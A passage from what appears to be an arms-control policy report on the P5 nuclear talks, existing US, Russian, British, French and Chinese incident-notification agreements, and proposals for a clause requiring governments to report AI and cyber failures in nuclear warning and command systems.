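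The governments also published much less. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) notes that the five regularly issued joint positions up to 2016. That year's joint statement had eighteen numbered paragraphs. Russia's press release on the Riyadh meeting of February 2024 is a single sentence giving the participants, place and date. Its release on the Geneva meeting that July adds only that China would soon take the chair. China's five-sentence account of the Dubai meeting reports that the five talked candidly about their doctrines and considered such talks timely for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

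Britain, which took the chair in September 2025, reported two meetings, the second in December. The delegates discussed their doctrines, how each country perceives strategic risk, and what practical steps might reduce that risk. Shah thinks these exchanges lack depth. The five have mostly listed causes of risk, which they are unlikely to agree on, and their formal presentations on doctrine do little to test how the others interpret them.

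Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted new measures, but in the months before April 2026 both were willing to discuss specific types of tools. Some participants say that the lower-ranking officials often have more substantive discussions than their superiors did, which could help with a subject as technical as software failures in warning systems. But these officials cannot commit their governments, so anything they worked out would still need approval from superiors who have apparently not met in this format for five years.

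### The French chair

France took over the chair from Britain between late May and early October 2026. On 22 May its disarmament ambassador, Lazar-Sury (2026), said in *Remarques conclusives* that France's term would begin "this summer", and France was chair by the time of the New York meeting.

France's foreign minister announced a five-point programme on 27 April in *Statement by the Minister* (2026): measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty, discussions on strategic stability, and more openness in national reports. A few days later, the French ambassador explained in *Pillar I* (Lazar-Sury, 2026) that reducing strategic risks meant intensifying work on concrete measures, both among the nuclear-weapon states and with countries that have no nuclear weapons. A duty to report AI failures would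 fit under that point, although neither speaker proposed one.

France's Lazar-Sury told the Review Conference on its last day that all five had shown a will to open a substantive dialogue on confidence and strategic risk, and to examine risk reduction measures. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reports that Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, who presided over the conference, also saw a growing shared interest in risk reduction. Both were describing what other governments want, and the five have published no joint text confirming it. In the April speech, the foreign minister had also accused Russia of disgracing itself with nuclear threats and China of lacking transparency, which probably made the chair's job harder.

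The October round in New York took place on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It is public knowledge only because several diplomats described it anonymously to the Arms Control Association. They said it was meant to improve mutual understanding of doctrines and postures.

A dispute over nuclear testing ran alongside the talks. In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed that the five discuss ways to monitor nuclear tests better. On 8 October, in the week of the P5 meeting, the US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw used a public event to accuse China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and repeated a disputed charge that Russia had also tested in secret. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation confrontational, and the prospects for the monitoring talks are now unclear. The dispute suggests that it will be hard to get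 the five to report software failures to each other. Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion, whereas most of the evidence of an AI failure inside a command network stays with the government that owns the network.

### AI and cyber in the official record

The official texts from 2009 to 2025 collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies contain no reference to AI or cyber operations. France's five points do not include them either.

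Experts close to the talks give the same impression. In 2025 Countryman listed thirteen topics for the five to discuss, several of them already familiar from the P5 process. The list included AI in nuclear command but not cyber intrusions. In an April 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Shah called the lack of structured P5 talks on AI a growing gap.

Someone may still have raised the subject. The collection contains only selected documents, the meetings are closed, and since 2022 the press releases have been too short to show what the delegates discussed. A British or Chinese official could easily have brought up AI during the recent talks on perceptions of risk. But the record does rule out any published agreement, and as far as outsiders can tell, the five would have no earlier work to build on.

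### How the process runs

The P5 process has no secretariat. The state in the chair, known as the coordinator, organises the formal conference and coordinates the work for about a year. Hoell and Persbo found that senior officials also met on the margins of the NPT's preparatory meetings and of the UN disarmament committee, while ambassadors held consultations in Geneva and monthly dinners in Vienna. Under the work plan in 2019 and 2020, Britain led the talks on doctrine, France led those on fissile material, and China led the work on the glossary and the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone.

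Much of the P5 process rests on habit. Officials told Hoell and Persbo that it is "inherently informal" and that they did not want the work plan to become a fixed requirement. They argued that a loose format lets them adjust quickly when circumstances change. The loose format also lets them avoid commitments. Hoell and Persbo warn that presenting the talks as a first step towards negotiations would put off some of the five.

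Because the talks run on consensus, each member can slow them down without openly refusing. The five met in New York in October 2019 to discuss their nuclear doctrines, which they had exchanged in advance so that they could question each other about them. They planned another meeting for November in Geneva, then moved it to January because one country's experts were unavailable. It had still not taken place by July 2020. The pandemic began during those months, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was deliberate.

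The chair can set the pace, as China did in 2018, suggest topics and invite outsiders, but it cannot make the others attend. Countryman urged Britain to schedule nine or ten meetings during its year as chair and to bring back the undersecretaries for the last one. Britain reported two meetings in its submission to the 2026 Review Conference.

No treaty or charter restricts the agenda of the P5 talks, so a determined chair could probably get an AI or cyber incident clause discussed. A working notification duty is harder, because someone in each capital has to be able to send and receive warnings at any hour. A process of occasional meetings with no staff of its own cannot provide that.

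### Cartel, talking shop or useful contact

Browne, who founded the talks, told the Arms Control Association in 2014 that Britain had meant to create a force for progress but had inadvertently created a cartel. Some non-nuclear-weapon states also call the process a cartel, meaning that the consultations help the five keep their nuclear monopoly.

Some evidence supports the charge. Despite their other differences, the five readily agreed to oppose the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which other countries negotiated in 2017 out of frustration with the pace of disarmament. The five had warned against such efforts in 2016, and in Beijing in 2019 they jointly reaffirmed their opposition to the treaty. Their agreements on disarmament mainly restate their support for goals they had already accepted.

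A milder complaint is that the process produces only talk. Officials reply that the talks are valuable in themselves. One told Hoell and Persbo that keeping the conversation going at all, given the state of relations, was a tremendous achievement. Officials from all five countries said that the talks clear up misunderstandings about one another's nuclear policies. Some outsiders also value the process. A diplomat from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve countries that includes Germany and Japan, called the doctrine talks "irreplaceably important".

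That claim is impossible to check. When outsiders at the 2020 London conference asked for examples of a misunderstanding that the talks had resolved, the five declined, probably to avoid embarrassing one another. Hoell and Persbo suggested that the five submit three examples in writing to the next Review Conference. Until the five provide such examples, the case for the doctrine talks depends on the participants' word.

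The claim that the talks kept officials in contact is stronger. According to Countryman, the P5 meetings in the three years after the invasion of Ukraine were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. The meetings in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai took place during the worst period in relations between Russia and the West since the cold war, and China also attended. The officials now know their counterparts, which would be of some help if one of them ever had to explain a strange event on a radar screen, but they have not yet agreed on a procedure for doing so.

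## Which incidents must nuclear-armed states already report to one another?

Since 1971, the United States and Russia have been required to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. This requirement predates hacking between governments, but its wording fits a cyber intrusion well. France and Britain also have accident agreements with Russia. None of these four countries appears to have such an agreement with China, and none of the existing agreements mentions AI.

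### The 1971 accident agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. It must give advance notice of planned missile launches that will cross its own borders in the other's direction. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side promises to act in a way the other will not misread, and may offer or request information but need not. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The agreement has no end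 date.

The rule on warning systems requires the country that notices something strange to report it, while most incident clauses expect the country at fault to do so. A government that sees odd objects on its screens, or finds that someone has tampered with its radar data, must tell its rival. In a false alarm this could help a good deal, because the rival could reply that it had launched nothing. The reply might be a lie, but officers could check it against data from their other sensors.

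A government probably would not report such an incident, because it would be admitting to the country it fears most that its warning systems may have failed. It also decides for itself whether the incident could lead to nuclear war. The Soviet Union apparently told Washington nothing about the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983, although the 1971 agreement had been in force for twelve years. Soviet officials could have argued that the danger ended when Petrov reported a malfunction. On that reading, a government never has to report a false alarm that its own officers catch in time, even though both sides could learn the most from these alarms at the least risk.

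The Soviet Union had wanted the accident agreement to be open to other countries, but the United States refused. *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement* (Sonnenfeldt, 1972), a declassified set of White House papers, records the reasons. American negotiators suspected the Soviets of trying to isolate China, which was unlikely to sign. They also thought that allies in close contact would hardly face the problems the agreement addressed. When France considered joining in early 1972, Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, told the US ambassador in Paris to make sure President Pompidou understood these objections. Britain had also asked about joining.

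### French and British agreements with Moscow

France and Britain then made their own agreements with the Soviet Union. The French and Soviet foreign ministers exchanged identical letters on 16 July 1976, which the American Society of International Law reprinted as *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). The British MP Frank Allaun described the agreement as a duty to warn the other side immediately, on the hotline, of an accidental nuclear attack, and asked the government to propose the same to Moscow (Hansard, 1976). Britain signed an agreement on the prevention of accidental nuclear war on 10 October 1977.

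British ministers explained both agreements in terms of weapons. A defence minister told Parliament that Britain, France and the United States all had procedures with the Soviet Union for reporting the accidental release of a nuclear weapon, and that they tested these regularly (Hansard, 1982). The minister did not mention warning systems, so a hacked radar station is harder to fit under the French and British agreements than under the American one. All three would cover a missile that software launched by mistake, because the cause of the accident does not matter.

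The London–Moscow hotline may be more useful here than the British agreement. Another defence minister said in Hansard (1984) that Britain could use it "in the event of any occurrence which might be open to misinterpretation". That would easily include an AI failure, although the statement describes an option rather than an obligation. The line dates from 1967, and in 1987 the two governments replaced its teleprinters with an encrypted fax link over satellite and cable, under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987). London writes in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side has to translate what it receives.

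Neither the French nor the British agreement appears to have ended, but there is little public evidence of whether or how the three governments have kept the procedures up to date.

### Ships, soldiers and command networks

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea mostly sets rules for how the two navies operate near each other. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists its main provisions. Ships must keep clear of one another and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, and pilots must not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. After a collision or another incident, each navy sends information to the other through the naval attaché at the other's embassy. Officials from both sides meet at least once a year to review the agreement. Ten similar agreements exist between other pairs of countries, including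 one that Britain and the Soviet Union signed in July 1986.

These rules were written for ships and aircraft with people on board. The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, and its definition of aircraft includes only manned ones. If a software error sent an autonomous drone into an American destroyer, Russia could argue that the agreement did not apply.

The 1989 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities comes closer to covering cyber incidents. It addresses interference with command-and-control networks, as well as soldiers who stray across a border and lasers that could blind a pilot, among other things. As Raynova summarises it, a side that detects such interference may inform the other. If the other side's personnel find that their own activities are the cause, they "shall take expeditious measures to terminate the interference".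 The procedure requires neither proof nor admission of hostile intent.

That procedure suits an AI cyber tool that has gone beyond its instructions, because the military that owns it can check and then stop it without first settling who is to blame.

The agreement was not written for computer networks, however, and fits them poorly in several ways. It applies to armed forces operating near each other in peacetime, whereas an intruder can be on another continent and may work for an intelligence agency. The interference must be able to injure personnel or damage equipment, and spies who only copy data do neither, at least at first. The victim may report the interference to the other side but has no duty to. The two militaries also exchange information about incidents through defence attachés, which is fast enough for a stray patrol but far too slow for a suspected attack on launch orders. Canada,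 Greece and the Czech Republic have similar agreements.

The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), covers all of the P5 except China, which is not a member. Under the document, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should give the others information quickly. A state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation and should receive one within 48 hours. These rules apply only within a European zone.

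The 1973 US-Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974) has the widest trigger of all. It requires the two countries to begin urgent consultations immediately if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, whether the risk comes from a border war or a software bug. But the duty begins only when a crisis is already visible, and governments have ignored it. Four months after the signing, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces without first consulting Moscow.

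None of these US-Soviet agreements appears to have lapsed, and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's side of them.

### The risk reduction centres and the 2013 cyber measures

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had several duties to notify each other but no office responsible for doing so. In 1983 a working group under the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* how negotiations narrowed the proposal. The group wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in touch during a crisis, but the Soviet delegation insisted on a purely nuclear role. The centres that the two governments agreed on in September 1987 mainly pass on messages that other treaties require.

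The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. American staff translate incoming messages immediately and send them to the agencies concerned. Most messages follow a format the governments agreed on beforehand, so senior officials don't have to approve each one. Either centre can also send messages that no treaty requires.

Since 1988 the two countries have used the centres to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area, according to PNND's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988). A warning officer who knows that a test is due has good grounds for doubting software that reports an attack from the same place. But the agreement does not cover launches of smaller missiles, and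 it cannot help when software reports a launch that never happened.

In June 2013 the two presidents extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, so that either government could use the link to ask the other about an incident of national concern. The governments also connected their national computer emergency teams and set up a direct line between senior cyber officials in the White House and the Kremlin. These arrangements were political and did not oblige either side to report anything.

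The cyber link has seen little use. The American centre's director told Gottemoeller and Zhukov that there were 26 cyber messages between 2017 and 2022, including messages to and from other OSCE countries. Over the same six years the centre exchanged 12,892 notifications under New START. Washington first used the OSCE's cyber notification system to tell its partners about SolarWinds, an intrusion into American networks that it blamed on Russia. The United States was reporting an attack that Russia denied, rather than a mistake of its own. It is unclear whether the US-Russian cyber measures still operate.

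### Which of the ten pairs have an agreement

The table shows the arrangements that connect each of the ten pairs of P5 states. For launches, several pairs rely on the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment to announce ballistic missile launches. China has not joined it.

| Pair | Accident agreement | Launch notification | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | 1971 | 1988 agreement | Since 1963 |
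| France–Russia | 1976 | Hague Code | Since 1966 |
| UK–Russia | 1977 | Hague Code | Since 1967 |
| China–Russia | None known | Bilateral agreement | Since the 1990s |
| US–China | None known | None known | Yes, and a separate defence link |
| UK–China | None known | None known | Unclear |
| France–China | None known | None known | Unclear |
| US–UK | None known | Hague Code | Allied channels |
| US–France | None known | Hague Code | Allied channels |
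| UK–France | None known | Hague Code | Allied channels |

All three accident agreements are with Moscow. The United States, Britain and France have none with one another, but those gaps matter least because, as Kissinger said in 1972, their militaries talk to each other constantly. An American officer who saw a strange track over the Atlantic would be unlikely to suspect a British attack.

The main gap is China, which has a launch-notification agreement only with Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that Russia uses its centre to send China notices under two agreements from the 1990s on troops and exercises near their shared border, so China has some experience of routine military notifications. It has no such routine with the United States. China did notify the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but no agreement required it to.

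A false alarm caused by AI would also be hardest to clear up between the United States and China. Both militaries are adopting AI, and their ships and aircraft meet regularly in the western Pacific. If a Chinese warning system misidentified an American space launch as a missile, China would have no duty to tell anyone, and the United States would have no agreed procedure for explaining the launch.

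### How the channels have performed

The US and Russian centres test their line every two hours, with a person at each end, so both sides would notice within hours if it failed.

The best-known use of the centre outside the treaties came on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised its military alert after the terrorist attacks, and the military link at the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre, which had practised every day, and his message reached Moscow. It said that US forces had moved to a higher alert, known as DEFCON 3, and that this was not directed at Russia. In October 1973 the United States had gone to the same alert level without telling Moscow. Nobody can show that the 2001 message prevented anything, since relations were good at the time and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush.

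In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket, and Russia's warning system flagged it as a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases that authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the defence ministry or the officers at the radar screens, for reasons that are still unknown. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached them, since that centre is part of the defence ministry. This is plausible, though both of them favour such centres. A notification duty for AI incidents would run the same risk if the notices went to a foreign ministry's cyber desk and the warning officers worked somewhere else.

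The link also kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 New START notifications and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notifications on its own until June, hoping Russia would return. Officials on both sides confirmed that year that the two governments were still exchanging launch notifications and test messages. The centres did not stop Russia's nuclear threats during the war, but they were not designed to. The end of New START is a bigger worry for their future because the treaty accounted for about two fifths of the American centre's traffic with all countries in 2022, and operators get less practice when they handle fewer real messages.

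The United States has had almost the opposite experience with China. Elmgren and Koh list several failures in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The two militaries later set up a Defense Telephone Link, but China did not use it in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, or in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. During the balloon incident, Beijing also turned down the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

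China refused to take American calls in 1999, when the United States wanted to explain its mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2023, when Washington wanted an explanation for the Chinese balloon over US territory. A duty to notify would have changed little in 1999, because Washington was already trying to notify Beijing. A rule about who must call whom would therefore not be enough.

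The telephone link's more basic defect is that setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. A missile would land long before then, and even a slow-moving cyber crisis could be over. The link is therefore useful for arranging a conversation between ministers, but not for checking an alarm.

China's reluctance has two credible explanations, which lead to different remedies. In a 2023 paper for NPT members, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, China insisted that preventing crises comes before controlling them, and accused unnamed states of calling for lower nuclear risks while creating crises. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China, which is what China wants to stop. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also point out that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that senior leaders do not constantly supervise.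 Frequent low-level messages might fix a problem of habit, but if China is using silence to put pressure on Washington, it will probably do the same on any new line.

The 1998 US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement gives some support to each view. It provides for regular meetings between officers from both sides on safety at sea and in the air, but contains no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat it as a model for AI because Washington and Beijing have been able to sustain talks that are narrow, regular and useful to both sides. The consultations have lasted for more than a quarter of a century. But China cancelled the 2022 round in retaliation for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the officers did not meet again until April 2024, even though the two navies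 were watching each other closely around Taiwan during that time. The talks are good evidence that the two militaries can discuss past incidents, but much weaker evidence that they would keep talking in a crisis. It is too early to know whether the US-China AI incident channel of September 2026 will do better.

### What the old wording covers and what it misses

If an intruder altered the data coming from an American early-warning radar, the 1971 agreement would require the United States to tell Russia as soon as it saw signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. This duty would apply whether the intruder was Russian, Chinese or a criminal gang, and whether a person or an AI agent had done the work. Although the two countries agreed to the clause before either had a computer network worth hacking, it is probably the strongest cyber incident clause between any two nuclear-armed states.

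Hidden code that has not yet done anything is a harder case. A lawyer could argue that its mere presence in a system is not interference. The victim might agree, if only to keep watching the intruder without revealing that it had found the code. The 1971 wording also may not cover networks that carry launch orders, since it refers to communications related to missile warning. The 1989 agreement does cover command networks, with the limits on place, harm and duty described above.

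If an AI error leads to a possible nuclear detonation, Russia's accident agreements with the United States, Britain and France apply. Such an accident is the least likely kind of AI incident, because militaries are not known to let AI control nuclear weapons. Errors in warning software or in the advice that leaders receive are more likely, but existing agreements cover them much less well.

If a warning program mistakes a harmless space launch for a missile attack and no intruder is involved, the 1971 agreement's duty to report interference does not apply. The duty to report unidentified objects might, but only if the system classes the object as unidentified. A modern classifier gives the object a label and a confidence score. If it reports a missile with 97 per cent confidence, the officers have an identification, even though it is wrong. The agreement would then oblige them to notify Moscow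 of an unclear radar signal but not of a confident misidentification, which is more dangerous.

The promise to avoid misinterpretation in other unexplained nuclear incidents still applies, as does the option to ask for information. A government would have reason to ask only if it doubted its own software, because otherwise nothing would seem unexplained.

No notification duty among the P5 requires a state to report that its AI adviser misread a military exercise as preparation for war. Only the 1973 duty to consult might apply, but it covers only the United States and Russia, and only once their relations already appeared to carry a risk of nuclear war. By then, the government with the faulty adviser would believe that the risk came from the other side.

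## What has been proposed, and how would an incident clause work in a crisis?

Since 2023, outside experts have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Most of the proposals are short lists of aims, and the most detailed one covers only the United States and China. Together they contain nearly everything an incident clause needs, but none includes a deadline.

Two of the proposals address all five governments. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* (2023) lists ten priorities. Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, wrote them with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and with advice from 24 experts from the five countries. The two organisations did not expect governments, or even other experts, to accept them easily. Strategic Foresight Group also co-wrote the second proposal, the Future of Life Institute's framework of February 2025, which is longer and concentrates on AI in nuclear command,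 control and communications (NC3). Countryman suggests changes to the P5 talks themselves, as does Shah in the European Leadership Network's commentary.

The other proposals are for Washington and Beijing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published Elmgren and Koh's design for an incident channel and Godek and Elmgren's plan for a standing dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government had publicly endorsed their ideas when AsiaOne reported on them, but later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

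### What sets off the duty to notify

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to contact each other quickly when AI in a nuclear command system malfunctions "or in case of any doubt". That wording would cover a warning program that labels a space launch as a missile with high confidence, a case the older agreements handle badly. But it is too vague to enforce, because officers at a warning centre have doubts all the time, and a government that kept quiet about an embarrassing failure could always claim it had no doubts.

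Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more strictly, as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, do not count. This definition would cover a runaway program that shuts down hospitals, but it works less well for nuclear systems. If an AI agent strays into a satellite ground station's systems and only reads data, it injures nobody and damages nothing. The danger lies in what the other government concludes when it finds the agent.

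The trigger for a nuclear incident clause therefore has to reflect how an event looks to the other side. It could cover any event that another party might take for an attack on its nuclear forces or warning systems, or for preparations for one. An officer would still have to guess what a rival might think, but a few examples in the text, such as entry into a foreign warning network or an armed drone that has stopped responding to its operators, would make that easier. The trigger should also not depend on whether AI was involved, because a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a program entered the commands on its computers, and the party that sent them may not know at first either.

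The parties to an incident clause would have to agree on its definitions. The Future of Life Institute proposes expanding the P5's nuclear glossary to include AI, and Godek and Elmgren make shared definitions the first task of their proposed dialogue. Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. The new US-China channel shows how governments can skip this step. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence", while Beijing announced one for "AI incidents". In mid-November it was still unclear what would justify an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

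### What the message contains

AsiaOne describes Jiang's hotline as a way for a government to explain strange behaviour by one of its AI systems before its rival took it for a deliberate act. The government could say that the event was accidental or unauthorised, or reply that it was under investigation. Elmgren and Koh want a standard form for factual, technical information that excludes accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. They would borrow categories from existing schemes, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's reporting framework. Those schemes are mainly for people who study an incident afterwards, so a version for duty officers would have to be much shorter.

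A useful first message might read: "At 02:14 GMT one of our automated systems entered a network of yours without orders. We stopped it at 02:41. We do not yet know everything it did there and will write again by 03:30." The receiver can check both times against its own records. It also knows when to expect the next message, so silence until 03:30 need not cause alarm.

Elmgren and Koh also distinguish three levels of use, building on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Routine exchanges keep the staff in practice, and an urgent message stands out because it comes in a different form. The first two levels matter most for a nuclear clause, because two governments in a military confrontation are unlikely to repair a warning network together.

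### Who sends it and who answers

Elmgren and Koh prefer links between civilian agencies because military links are more likely to break when relations worsen. In one version of their design, the US State Department would lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with the leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, its chief AI regulator. Jiang proposes a military hotline instead. Shah wants secure links between the national control authorities of all five countries, and Su and colleagues would begin by adapting existing hotlines.

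The civilian design makes sense for a stolen AI model. After an intrusion into a warning network, though, a foreign ministry's AI desk would have to find out what its own cyber command was running at the time, then get the answer to the other side's warning officers, who need it most. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch got lost on this kind of route. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center offers a compromise, with a director from the State Department and a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, as deputy director. Elmgren and Koh suggest a similar centre for AI, but with a deputy from the civilian AI agency. A centre that handled nuclear incidents would need a military officer as deputy.

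The person who answers must also be allowed to say something. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Leaders could approve standard replies in advance, including a simple acknowledgement. Sending one would be less risky for a duty officer than improvising. Approved replies would not help if Beijing stayed silent on purpose.

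The design is harder with five countries than with two. Elmgren and Koh keep their channel bilateral because fewer parties mean lower costs and fewer competing agendas. Countryman wants new crisis communication mechanisms among all five capitals. Shah suggests that the five first map their existing channels, compare how they maintain them, and build backup routes, and that they also explore a shared platform. But a shared platform would let London and Paris read what Russia tells Beijing about a software failure, which Russia would probably not want. A common form sent over separate lines looks more practical.

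### How fast

The Future of Life Institute asks for "quick communication", and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants prompt warnings, according to EconoTimes. Elmgren and Koh design their channel for "time-sensitive" incidents. None of them specifies a time limit in minutes or hours.

A reporting deadline that runs from the incident itself may pass before an honest government knows there is anything to report, but one that runs from discovery lets a dishonest government claim it discovered the incident late. A right to ask questions partly solves this problem, because the deadline can run from the victim's question and both sides know exactly when that was asked. The other government then has to reply, even if only to say that it is investigating.

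No such deadline would help much with a false missile alarm, because leaders would have to decide within minutes. Advance notice of real launches is more useful in that case. So is the Strategic Foresight Group's idea of common P5 guidelines for extending the time needed to launch nuclear weapons, because a government with a longer launch procedure has more time to receive a message.

### Whether a message admits fault

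Governments will hesitate to send a message that a rival can later use against them. To address this, Elmgren and Koh make the channel voluntary and keep blame out of it. The US-China channel of September 2026 seems to follow the same approach. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification.

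A clause could add that no message counts as an admission of responsibility. That would protect the sender from legal claims under the agreement but not from embarrassment, and the three labels in Jiang's proposal differ considerably in how much the sender admits by using them. A government that calls an incident "accidental" admits a mistake. One that calls it "unauthorised" admits that it has lost control of part of its own forces, which might frighten the other side more than reassure it. A government admits almost nothing by saying "under investigation", so it can send that label at once, but an attacker can also do so.

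Elmgren and Koh would also use other channels for incidents that are clearly hostile and have been traced to a state. This would keep quarrels out of the channel they propose. In a nuclear crisis, however, the victim will suspect its adversary immediately, and it should be able to ask about an incident before establishing whether it was hostile.

### What the clause would forbid

The two proposals for all five states contain the broadest bans. The Strategic Foresight Group's tenth measure is a multilateral agreement against cyberattacks on NC3 and data poisoning in early-warning systems. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from. The Future of Life Institute would also ban cyberattacks on crisis communication channels. It would forbid governments from using AI to falsify data about the readiness of nuclear forces, deliberately spreading poisoned datasets, or building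 systems that might start a pre-emptive strike on their own based on a prediction.

Other organisations limit their proposals to particular countries or equipment. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposes that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, recommended in 2025 that the major powers promise not to target NC3 satellites, which it considers a first step that would demand little of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a possible treaty that would also protect early-warning radars on the ground and the people who run the system. It thinks distrust makes a binding treaty impossible for now and recommends confidence-building measures in the meantime.

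Sisson and Jiang propose narrower rules. According to AsiaOne, Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. A general could still order such an attack under either rule, which makes the rules easier for armed forces to accept. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to something similar in November, that no major military operation should take place without a human involved.

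For accidents, though, the narrower rules work better. The Future of Life Institute's general ban covers AI that a state uses "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access", so it would not cover an agent that entered a warning network by mistake. Sisson's rule makes an attack that no human ordered a violation in itself, which gives the government a reason to keep its agents under control beforehand. A good clause would contain both rules, one for deliberate intrusions and one for software that acts without orders.

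Su and colleagues doubt that states will give up whole categories of technology. They prefer rules on behaviour, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1989. Such rules could, for example, set out how AI-enabled drones must behave near another country's missile submarines. The rules could build on the voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea in the western Pacific, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

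### Meetings before and after an incident

Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with four functions, one of which is to review each incident afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups with technical officials, company representatives, and cybersecurity staff from military and civilian agencies. The companies belong in these subgroups because they may be the only ones who can explain why a model acted as it did.

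The Future of Life Institute proposes technical meetings at which the P5 would check whether they are keeping their commitments. Senior military leaders would meet every two years, which is far too infrequent for reviewing an incident but could be often enough for changing the rules. The institute also proposes an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Expecting resistance, it suggests that the agency could start with joint training.

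Shah's ideas are more modest and closer to what the P5 process already does. The working group on AI would include technologists, because delegations need them to discuss how software fails. For the talks on doctrine, Shah proposes that each country walk through an imaginary escalation in general terms, and that outside experts run exercises and report back. Countries could use either format to test an incident clause before signing it. Countryman proposes that all five states review their own safeguards against accidental nuclear war by a common procedure and publish the results. Su and colleagues think these fail-safe reviews should cover AI model failures and threats to information security.

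### A crisis, minute by minute

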